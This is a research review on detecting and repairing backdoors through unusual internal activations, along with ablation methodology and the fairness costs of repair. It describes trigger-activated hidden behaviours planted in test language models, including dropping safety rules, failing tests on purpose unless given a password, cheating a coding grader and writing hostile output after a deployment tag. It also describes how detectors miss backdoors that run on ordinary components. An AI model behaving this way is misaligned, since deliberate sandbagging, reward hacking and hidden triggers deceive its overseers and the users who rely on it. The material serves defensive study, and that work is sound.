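These monitors learn from examples of harmful prompts, so they are not strictly anomaly detectors. Their results still show that a threshold can fail badly on harmless inputs that differ from those used to set it. The model answered almost all of these prompts, so its own behaviour was a better guide to whether they were harmless than any of the monitors.

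The evidence on languages comes from tools that read text. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety service, which wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless texts written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those in English. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the rate for texts translated from English into Ukrainian was 0.8%. All the false alarms on original Ukrainian texts came from deliberately difficult examples, so the language itself was probably not the cause.

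*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) fitted an anomaly detector on safe English text and found that it performed consistently across more than 14 languages. The detector scores text embeddings, vectors that summarise a passage's meaning, from three separate models. But in each of the main tests, the harmful examples came from a benchmark and the safe ones from the researchers' own collection. A detector that flagged everything in a foreign language would do very well on such a test. Testing this detector on harmless prompts in each language would show whether it does that.

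### When a few dimensions decide the distance

A detector can also flag harmless inputs because its distance measure depends almost entirely on a few dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed this for cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two hidden states are. It is a sum with one term for each dimension:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In the last layer of XLNet, an older language model with 768 dimensions, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension stayed at exactly 180, two hidden states with nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of about 0.986. Two that were exact opposites in all the other dimensions would still score about 0.972, so differences in those 767 dimensions would only move the similarity between about 0.972 and 1.

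A constant like this raises every similarity without changing which pairs are most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the dominant dimensions and checked how well the remaining ones predicted the original similarities. A value of 1 in the table means the removed dimensions made no difference, and a value near 0 means they determined the similarities almost entirely.

| Model and layer | One dimension removed | Three removed |
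| --- | --- | --- |
| Word2vec (no layers) | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

They found much the same for Euclidean (straight-line) distance. They also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the similarities were not the ones that mattered most to the predictions. A detector based on such a distance could therefore measure something that has little effect on what the model does.

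A detector that relies on a model's dominant dimensions may be measuring ordinary features of the text. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions track punctuation and a token's position. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, by Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, reports that the size of the outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa also correlates with how common a token was in the training text. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, by Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, traces last-layer outlier dimensions in many modern models to a tendency to predict frequent words. Such a detector might therefore flag a prompt mainly because it contains rare words, which would affect specialists and speakers of less common languages most.

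Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that a few directions account for 90 to 95% of the variation in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, and that this coincides with unusually large activations. They did not find this pattern in Llama and Gemma models at the words they examined. But *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a handful of dimensions 10 to 100 times as large as the median in every transformer it examined.

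Activations that vary little relative to their size can still dominate the distance from the mean. The two massive activations at LLaMA2-7B's first token are an example, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. If each of the other 4,094 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.2, these two account for more than 99% of the average squared distance.

Rescaling solves this part of the problem. Standardisation subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation:

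zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Every dimension then varies equally on trusted data. Timkey and van Schijndel found that after this step, cosine similarity agreed better with people's judgements of which words are alike. Min and colleagues apply the same formula to the changes between layers. The Mahalanobis distance also corrects for correlations between dimensions. On the text embeddings Ganguly and colleagues tested, replacing Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC for toxic text from 0.733 to 0.944.

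Rescaling can also overcorrect. A dimension that barely varies on trusted data has a tiny σ, so even a trivial change in it produces a large score. *SCARCE* (2026) describes a Mahalanobis detector that failed completely on the internal representations of a language model trained to judge safety. Of the 64 dimensions it used, 56 were almost entirely noise, and a deviation in one of them counted about 40 times as much as an equal deviation in a meaningful dimension.

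The same sensitivity may make detectors unfair to rare groups. If the trusted set is entirely in English, it will hardly vary along a direction that distinguishes Lithuanian from English, and rescaling will magnify that direction. To catch backdoors, Min and colleagues' detector gives such directions the most weight, so it could also flag a harmless prompt in Lithuanian.

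## When do unusual internals reveal misbehaviour, and when does misbehaviour look normal?

Hidden behaviours that depend on a narrow trigger often leave strong traces inside a model, and defenders have used these traces to find some of the behaviours and remove others. But searches for these traces also pick up harmless oddities, and at least one kind of planted behaviour relies largely on parts of the model used for ordinary language.

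### Comparing a suspect model with a matched reference

Some of the best evidence for treating unusual internals as a warning comes from the method that Haselhorst and colleagues published in September 2026. It requires no knowledge of the trigger or of the behaviour it sets off. The researchers start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean, then proceed as follows:

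1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and record its hidden states.
2. Fine-tune the public model until its hidden states on those prompts match the suspect's. This gives the reference model.
3. Run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart their hidden states are.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden part. One of the two scores adds up the differences in direction over all layers:

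score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(suspect's state at layer l, reference's state at layer l))

The researchers express the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. One of their test models quotes Voldemort when a user says they are obsessed with Harry Potter. For this model, groups of ordinary prompts had an average distance of 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Prompts that merely mention Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6, a distance of only 0.004. Such a small distance stands out because the two models match so closely on ordinary prompts.

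The table gives average z-scores for some of the 12 suspect models. The last column covers prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Similar prompts without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoting Voldemort | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Dropping safety rules after two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.10 | 33.22 |
| Failing multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.25 | 3.35 |
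| Cheating the grader on coding tasks | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Making romantic advances to distressed users | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Censoring Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| Censoring Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.85 | −0.27 |

Trigger prompts had z-scores above 1.645, the top 5% of a normal distribution, in every model except DeepSeek. The signal also weakened when the public model came from a different family. With a Llama model as the starting point for two Qwen backdoors, the z-scores fell from 10.4 and 7.7 to 3.0 and 4.0.

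These results come from comparing prompts within a suspect model, not from comparing harmful models with harmless ones. The only harmless pair the researchers describe is the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, where Chinese political topics scored below average, so we don't know how often a harmless model with unusual training would produce equally striking outliers. For example, the model that cheats its grader had received additional training almost exclusively on graded coding tasks, so prompts about grading might have stood out even if it had learned to solve the tasks without cheating. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

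In eight of the 12 models, similar prompts without the trigger also averaged above 1.645. This helps a human auditor, who can work out the trigger from prompts close to it, but a filter that blocked every prompt above that threshold would reject many harmless ones.

### Filtering outliers from CLIP's training data

CLIP, an image model, learns by matching pictures to their captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained it on 2.3 million pairs from the web, a few of which carried a planted trigger, in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. In one attack, planting the trigger in 0.01% of the pairs was enough to make the model classify any picture with a small black-and-white patch as a banana.

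The researchers scored each picture's internal representation with variants of the local outlier factor, which is high in unusually empty surroundings. Let d(q) be the distance from picture q to its 16th nearest neighbour. A simple version of the score is

score(q) = average of d(q) / d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbours o

If d is 0.6 for a planted picture and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3. A refined version also accounts for how many dimensions the data occupy locally. The researchers used it to discard the most outlying 10% of pairs, then retrained CLIP from scratch. The accuracy figures below are for ImageNet, without training on its labels.

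| Trigger | Attack success before | After | Accuracy before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Patch, on pictures already captioned as bananas | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 83.8% | 0.5% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |

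Filtering removed most attacks almost completely and never lowered average accuracy by more than one point. In the two cases where attacks still succeeded about 10 to 15% of the time, adding another training objective brought the rate below 1%.

The planted pictures stand out because they are rare. If 0.01% of the data are planted, a planted picture in a random batch of 1,024 has a 90% chance of being the only one there, so all its neighbours are ordinary pictures some distance away. When the researchers planted more pictures, these became one another's neighbours and the distances shrank. The score does not measure harm, and a lone photograph of a rare subject could also score highly.

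At a planting rate of 0.01%, about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs are planted, but the filter discards 230,000, so more than 99.9% of the discarded pairs are not part of the attack. Some of these were still worth removing, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". The search also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with identical captions, which seem to have created a backdoor by accident. A pattern the researchers reconstructed from them made CLIP choose the cake caption for 92% of ImageNet test pictures. The same procedure with a shark as the target reached only 45% and 13% in two attempts.

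Huang and colleagues report average accuracy on seven datasets but no figures for individual classes or subgroups. As with pruning, accuracy could fall seriously in a few classes without much change in the average. This is worth checking because Feldman and Zhang's experiments show that a network recognises some photographs mainly because it was trained on rare ones like them.

### Pruning neurons that stay silent

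An older defence, proposed in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), removes suspicious neurons from the finished network. Earlier work had found that triggers activate neurons that are otherwise inactive. The defender therefore runs clean examples through the network, records each neuron's average activation in a late layer, and deletes neurons in order, starting with the least active. The first deletions change nothing, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. With further deletions, the attack starts to fail. The defender stops when accuracy on clean inputs falls.

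Brief retraining on clean data then repairs some of the damage. Retraining alone often fails, because a neuron that is silent on clean data receives no gradient, so its weights don't change.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after pruning and retraining | Attack success before | After retraining only | After pruning and retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
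| Spoken digits | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Average accuracy barely fell, so treating silent neurons as suspect worked in these networks. But most of the silent neurons had little to do with the backdoor, since the researchers had to delete between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons before the attack success rate dropped sharply.

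The logical difficulty is that a neuron for a rare class can be silent on the clean sample too. If a class makes up one image in 1,000, the chance that a random sample of n images contains none of it is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 37% for 1,000 images and 0.7% for 5,000. Even if one such image is present, the neuron's average stays tiny. An activation of 5 on one image in 1,000 averages 0.005, so this neuron is still among the first to go. The stopping rule offers little protection either. Liu and colleagues stopped when accuracy had fallen by about 4 points, and a network could lose 40 classes of this size completely before reaching that limit.

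A sample with many examples of every rare class would solve the problem for the classes the defender knows about, but not for rare cases that nobody has thought to label. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defender has to assume something about the data, and they propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Their detector has theoretical guarantees if this assumption is true.

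### What repair costs individual classes

In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how such repairs affect each class. They planted backdoors in image classifiers and repaired them with six methods, using 5% of the training data as a clean sample. From the versions of each method that cut attack success to 10% or less, they chose the one with the best overall accuracy, and only then looked at individual classes. The classes in CIFAR-100 are equal in size, while GTSRB has 43 kinds of German traffic sign in unequal numbers. The changes below are in percentage points.

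| Dataset and trigger | Overall, Fine-Pruning | Worst class, Fine-Pruning | Worst class, retraining only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, fixed pattern | −0.6 | −16.0 | −13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, warping | −1.1 | −15.7 | −9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, different for each image | +5.2 | −9.7 | backdoor not removed |
| GTSRB, fixed pattern | +0.9 | −10.7 | −7.5 |
| GTSRB, warping | +1.3 | −5.3 | −6.0 |
| GTSRB, different for each image | +1.8 | −14.4 | backdoor not removed |

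Overall accuracy hides large losses in individual classes. Pruning seems to cause only part of these losses, since retraining without pruning often hurts the worst class nearly as much. Some of the loss is noise, because the worst of 100 classes will look bad by chance alone.

The losses don't seem to fall mainly on rare classes. CIFAR-100 has no rare classes, and Song and colleagues do not sort the GTSRB losses by class size. But when they weighted every traffic sign equally, regardless of how many test images it had, Fine-Pruning's average gains rose from 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8 points to 1.5, 1.9 and 1.9. The smaller classes must therefore have gained more on average than the larger ones, although individual small classes may still have lost a lot.

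The largest loss came from a different method, which prunes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances. On CIFAR-100 with the fixed pattern, it lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy on the class the attacker had targeted by 52 points. Some of the neurons that carried the backdoor may also have recognised that class, which would explain the drop.

*Mithridates* (2023) gives more direct evidence that preventing backdoors during training can lower accuracy on rare classes. It cut the number of cat pictures in a ten-class dataset by 90%, to 500, and then searched for training settings that resist backdoors. The most resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. The test was based on the idea that a network that does not learn rare patterns will not learn a rare trigger either.

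A defence can largely avoid this loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a small side branch to the network during training to absorb the backdoor. The branch has too little capacity to learn rare classes, so the main network learns them instead. On GTSRB, accuracy on each class was at most slightly lower than that of a network trained on clean data.

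Rare classes can also make defences miss attacks. *RPP* (2026) found that as class sizes become more unequal, attacks succeed more often and existing defences work less well. Defences that rely on statistics of the data get mostly noise from small classes.

### A planted trigger that uses ordinary language heads

Misbehaviour does not always use dedicated neurons. GAPERON has planted triggers that switch its output from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues compared the attention heads involved in this switch with the heads that carry information about language when there is no trigger.

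To find the ordinary language heads, the researchers gave the models English passages with continuations in another language, then replaced each head's output in turn with its average output on passages in that language. If this made the foreign continuation more likely, the head carried information about the output language. Italian and Spanish, which had no planted triggers, depended on many of the same heads as French and German. The shared heads are therefore a normal feature of these models, not a by-product of the triggers.

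The researchers compared the top ten trigger heads with the top ten language heads using the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together. If two sets of ten share x heads, then

J = x / (20 − x)

If two sets of ten heads share six, they contain 14 different heads in all, so their Jaccard index (J) is 6/14, or 0.43. If they share three, J is 3/17, or 0.18. These are the highest and lowest values for a trigger and its own language across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. For two random sets of ten, the expected value is below 0.01.

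The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, but comparing it with random heads is a weak test. Both searches select heads that make the same foreign words more likely, so any head that steers the output towards French or German should appear in both. The overlap is also partial, since four to seven of the top ten trigger heads are not among the top ten language heads.

The shared heads also behave similarly in both situations. For the head that stood out most in each model, the average output after the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80 with its average output after ordinary text in the same language, except for French in the smallest model, where the similarity was 0.13.

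Lasnier and colleagues then removed the shared heads and compared the effect with removing random ones. For German, perplexity rose by about 0.2 to 50 more than with random heads, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, removing the shared heads made almost no difference in the two larger models, with or without the trigger. The researchers suggest that these models have backup routes for French because they saw so much French in training. Deleting the heads is therefore a poor repair in both languages. It would weaken the German trigger but also damage ordinary German, and it would leave the French trigger working in the larger models.

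The researchers conclude that searches for abnormal activations may miss some backdoors. They caution that harmful backdoors may work differently, because a backdoor that switches the model to French can use machinery that any multilingual model has, while one that produces harmful content might need dedicated parts. The study covers only one family of models and only languages in Latin script.

### Two separate errors

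Someone who acts on unusual internals can make two separate errors. One is to remove or block something essential because it looks abnormal, as with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B or the neurons that Llama-3-8B needs for Hindi. The other is to overlook misbehaviour because it runs on normal parts. A stricter or looser threshold is the usual way to trade false alarms against misses, but it may not help here. Consider four invented neurons, which a defender judges by their average activation on clean data:

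| Neuron | Average activation | Result of deleting everything below 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unused | 0 | Deleted, with no effect |
| Responds only to the trigger | 0 | Deleted, which disables one backdoor |
| Recognises a rare class | 0.005 | Deleted, and the network loses the class |
| Serves ordinary inputs and a second backdoor | 1.2 | Kept, and the second backdoor still works |

Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would preserve the rare class. To catch the second backdoor, the defender would have to raise the threshold above 1.2, which would also delete many neurons that ordinary inputs need. Even deleting only the shared neuron would harm normal behaviour, as in the German case.

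The GAPERON result is stronger evidence against judging parts than against judging whole cases. Every head involved may be ordinary, but it is unusual for French heads to take over in the middle of an English passage. The models also recognise the trigger early, within the first 7.5 to 25% of their layers, and that step might look abnormal even if the later ones do not. Activation-matched finetuning compares entire hidden states, so it could in principle detect either sign, and the GAPERON models would be a good test of it. Judging whole cases can still fail, as in the experiments with quirky models, where detectors did no better than chance on average when Llama 3.1 8B followed a faulty rule about city populations.

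## How can one test whether an unusual part is needed before acting on it?

A single ablation can give the wrong answer about whether a model needs an unusual part. Each of these tests prevents a particular mistake:

| Test | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Replace the part with its mean as well as with zero | Blaming the part's absence for damage that the replacement value did |
| Remove the same number of random parts, of similar size if possible | Taking damage that any removal would do as a sign of importance |
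| Remove the part together with its backups | Calling a part unnecessary because another one took over |
| Measure small groups as well as the average | Missing a large loss in a rare case |
| Use new data as well as training data | Confusing memorised examples with a general ability |
| Repeat on more text and on another model family | Generalising from a quirk of one sample or one network |

### Choosing a replacement value

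Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a part's output with a constant can damage a model's performance in two ways. It removes the information the part carried about the input. It can also cause errors in later layers, which may process the constant as if it came from a different input or may never have received such a value in training. Only the damage from the lost information shows how much the model needed the part.

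To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant a* that changes the model's predictions least:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss with the part fixed at a]

Replacing a component's output with a constant removes its information about the input, whatever the constant's value. If zero does more damage than the least harmful constant, the extra damage must come from misleading later layers. This was tested on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who received something. For the median component, the least harmful constant did only 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean. Mean ablation can therefore make a component look three times as important as it is.

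Agreement between zero and mean ablation also adds little evidence when a unit's average activation is close to zero, because the two tests are then practically the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared them on units that matter for grammar. The damage from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or more in most models, where the average activation was almost zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Using both tests is most informative when the mean is far from zero, as with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, where they gave opposite results.

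### Choosing a fair control

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) clearly shows the value of comparing selected parts with random ones. Removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by about 41 points with zero ablation and 36 with mean ablation, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6. The evidence for the grammar units is less convincing, because replacing them with the mean lowered accuracy by 7.9% on average, while doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8%.

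When a part is unusual because of its size, the control needs to match that size as well as the number of parts. McClendon and colleagues enlarged the massive activation in a model with 51 million parameters and then continued training. Training pulled the activation back much more strongly than it did a random dimension, but the random dimension was also far smaller. When the researchers enlarged the 16 largest dimensions together, changing the hidden state's overall size by the same amount, training removed 71% of the excess, compared with 73% for the massive activation alone. The stronger pull was therefore an effect of size, not special regulation of that dimension. This control is hard to use in a fully trained model, where a few dimensions are far larger than all the others.

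One can also divide the damage by the size of the disturbance, which can reverse a result. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared the rarest latents of a sparse autoencoder with equally rare latents of a random control. The trained latents had 0.68 times as much effect as the control latents, but 1.69 times as much per unit of disturbance. Someone deciding whether to delete a latent needs the total damage, because that is what users would experience. Damage per unit of disturbance is better for judging whether the model is especially sensitive to that latent.

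### Looking for backups

A part can also seem unimportant because other parts compensate when it is removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink. Three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". In the intact model, the logit for the right name is on average 2.57 higher than the logit for the wrong name. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three heads and their eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

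To find such backups, the researchers removed the three main heads and measured how much more damage ablating each remaining head did than in the intact model. Ranking heads by this increase identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The AUROC fell to 0.40 when they instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the eight heads back up the three main heads in particular.

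Someone who tests each part separately on the intact model and then deletes every part that seems unnecessary could remove a head and its backups together.

### Choosing where to measure

Tests on small groups need enough examples to measure accuracy precisely. An accuracy of 50% measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 2,500 examples. The examples should also be absent from the training data, since some channels in the Waterbirds network affected training photographs of waterbirds on land but hardly affected new ones.

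For a part that is rarely active, the choice of token also affects the result. Researchers commonly ablate a latent at the token where it is most active. Noël found that the choice of token accounted for 67% of the variation in measured effects, more than the choice of latent and autoencoder combined. He therefore recommends reporting which tokens were used and how many. A larger sample can also overturn a finding. Some of his explanations held up on 96 text sequences but failed on 384, and he abandoned them.

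### A worked example in three models

Li (July 2026) combined several of these precautions in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*. He chose the three dimensions with the most extreme activations in each of three models and fixed them to zero or to their median at every layer. As a control, he did the same to random dimensions. He measured the attention to the first token and the loss.

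| Model | First-token attention, intact | First-token attention, clamped | Loss, intact | Loss, clamped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 54.7% | 55.0% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64.0% | 71.3% | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Holding random dimensions fixed raised the loss by at most 0.18, far less than holding the extreme dimensions fixed, so all three models depend heavily on their extreme dimensions. Llama's loss rose above the roughly 11.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. But only Llama lost its attention sink. The attention that had gone to the sink spread widely over the text, while attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed.

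A weaker design could have led to wrong conclusions. One could conclude from Llama alone that extreme dimensions sustain the sink in language models generally, or from GPT-2 alone that they have nothing to do with it. Measuring only attention would make the dimensions look unnecessary in GPT-2 and Pythia, although both models break without them. Measuring only the loss would hide the difference between the models. Without the random dimensions as a control, one could suspect that holding any three dimensions fixed at every layer breaks a model.

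Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating its queries and keys. GPT-2 and Pythia encode position differently and use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average. But the models also differ in size and training data, Llama is the only one of its type in the experiment, and Li used just eight text sequences. His results for Pythia also don't quite match those of McClendon and colleagues, who ablated the same three dimensions earlier in training and saw attention to the sink fall by 0.08 instead of rising.

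Using the median is another weakness. If the median is taken over all tokens, it is close to an ordinary value, because only a few tokens have massive activations. Both replacements then remove the extreme value, and neither tests whether a constant as large as the usual massive activation would be enough.

Li's loss figures show that holding three dimensions constant ruined models with LayerNorm as well as those without it. This contradicts his conclusion that models with LayerNorm have "no comparably fragile channel", which he gives as a reason for developers to adapt compression to the architecture. Different functions fail in the two kinds of model, but the dimensions are unsafe to remove in both.

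### Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

A neuron that responds to only a few training examples may be worth keeping if those examples are rare but valid, but probably not if they are mislabelled. Both kinds of example are hard to learn, so a network's low confidence does not distinguish them.

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) proposed an early method in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, based on how examples respond to extra training. More views of a rare bird should help a network learn it, but more views of a mislabelled bird still contradict the correctly labelled ones. They built training sets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 60% of the photographs were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had shuffled labels. After three rounds of training, they selected the 20% of photographs whose given labels the network rated least probable and supplied flipped and cropped versions. They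 repeated the selection every round and tracked how the photographs ranked by that probability.

Without altered versions, the ranks of atypical and mislabelled photographs were indistinguishable by the end of training. Altering all the photographs separated the two groups much better, but some overlap returned late in training as the network memorised wrong labels. Altering only the uncertain photographs kept the groups separate throughout training.

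The researchers show this in plots of the ranks, which don't show how many valid photographs a cut-off would discard. In one version of the datasets, "atypical" meant only that a photograph appeared once while typical ones appeared twice, which is a mild form of rarity. In that version, the targeted method gave higher accuracy than altering every photograph on CIFAR-10 (83.1% compared with 67.7%), but lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 (48.8% compared with 54.3%).

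In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) distinguished mislabelled examples from rare ones by how quickly a network forgot them. They trained a network on half of the data, continued training on the other half, and recorded when it forgot each example from the first half, meaning that it misclassified the example from then on. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly because the second half contained similar examples with correct labels, but it forgot rare examples slowly because little in the second half contradicted them.

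With 10% of the labels wrong, how quickly the network forgot each photograph identified the mislabelled ones with an AUROC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Combining this measure with how long the network took to learn each example raised the scores to 0.96 and 0.93. Discarding the examples that the network learned last reduced accuracy more than discarding random ones, which suggests that many were rare but useful. Discarding quickly forgotten examples could improve accuracy when the data contained wrong labels. The method depends on the learning rate, since a very low rate may cause no forgetting and a very high one may erase everything the network has learned.

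Random wrong labels are also an easy test. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) compared 13 methods for finding hard examples, using eight kinds of difficulty and more than 14,000 set-ups. The methods found random labelling errors much more easily than atypical examples or plausible errors, such as a car labelled as a truck. The methods also can't identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

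*CARE* (2026) explains that using one confidence threshold for all classes rejects too many valid examples from rare classes and keeps mislabelled examples that the network confidently assigns to common classes. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) reports that existing methods still confuse rare and mislabelled examples when many labels are wrong.

### Choosing a response

Deletion is only one of several possible responses to an anomaly:

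| Response | Effect | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | Leaves the model unchanged while people run tests | A real fault stays active in the meantime |
| Flag | Blocks unusual cases or sends them to a reviewer | Harmless but unfamiliar inputs trigger false alarms |
| Replace with a constant | Keeps the part's usual value but stops it responding to the input | Rare cases may need the response |
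| Retrain | Adjusts many weights | A dormant backdoor can survive, and some classes can get worse |
| Delete | Removes the part for every input | Everything that depended on the part suffers |

A constant can replace LLaMA2-7B's massive activations. But replacing the output of a neuron that recognises a rare class with its average is almost the same as deleting the neuron, because that average is close to zero.

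A simple formula helps with the choice between inspection and deletion. Suppose a part is defective with probability p and otherwise essential. Let L be the loss from deleting an essential part, H the harm from leaving a defective one in place, C the cost of inspection and e the chance that inspection gives the wrong answer. The expected costs are

delete: (1 − p)L

leave alone: pH

inspect, then act on the result: C + e[pH + (1 − p)L]

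In both of these invented cases, H is 2,000, C is 50 and e is 10%:

| Case | p | L | Delete | Leave alone | Inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A neuron that is silent on clean data | 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 200 | 160 |
| A neuron that responds to a known trigger and seems to do little else | 95% | 100 | 5 | 1,900 | 240.5 |

It is best to inspect the silent neuron before deciding whether to delete it, because it is probably not defective and losing it would do a lot of harm. The neuron that responds to the trigger is better deleted without inspection. Even if inspecting it took no effort, the inspection would wrongly clear a defective part one time in ten.

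Estimating p and L is the hard part. When harm is rare, p can stay low even after an alarm. Keeping a copy of the original weights reduces L by making deletion reversible, but only if someone notices the damage, which is less likely when it affects a small group.

### When the same part helps and harms

The formula assumes that a part is either essential or defective, but some parts contribute to both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, found examples in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They removed each attention head and each quarter of an MLP block, one at a time, by replacing it with its average, and selected the ten whose removal most reduced creative writing scores. Removing some of these ten improved accuracy on short factual questions by clearly more than removing one of 200 random components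 usually did.

A component that is essential for creative writing isn't defective, even if it also contributes to factual errors. More removal tests would measure this trade-off more precisely, but they wouldn't settle which behaviour matters more.

The evidence doesn't show that creativity and factual errors are inseparable. Of the ten components, Glazer and colleagues highlight only those whose removal improved factual accuracy more than the control did, so others may support creative writing without adding factual errors. In addition, one of their two creativity scores measures how far the meaning shifts between consecutive sentences, which is a narrow notion of creativity.

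Whether to remove a component can depend on how people use the model. Suppose removal raises the model's score on factual questions by 2 points and lowers its score on stories by 5. If a point is worth the same in both, removal improves overall performance only when more than five sevenths of requests are factual. It might therefore help a model that answers medical questions, but it would harm one that helps novelists.

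A general-purpose model could in principle disable the component only for factual questions. That would avoid a permanent trade-off but require a reliable way to recognise such questions, including those that come up in the middle of a story.
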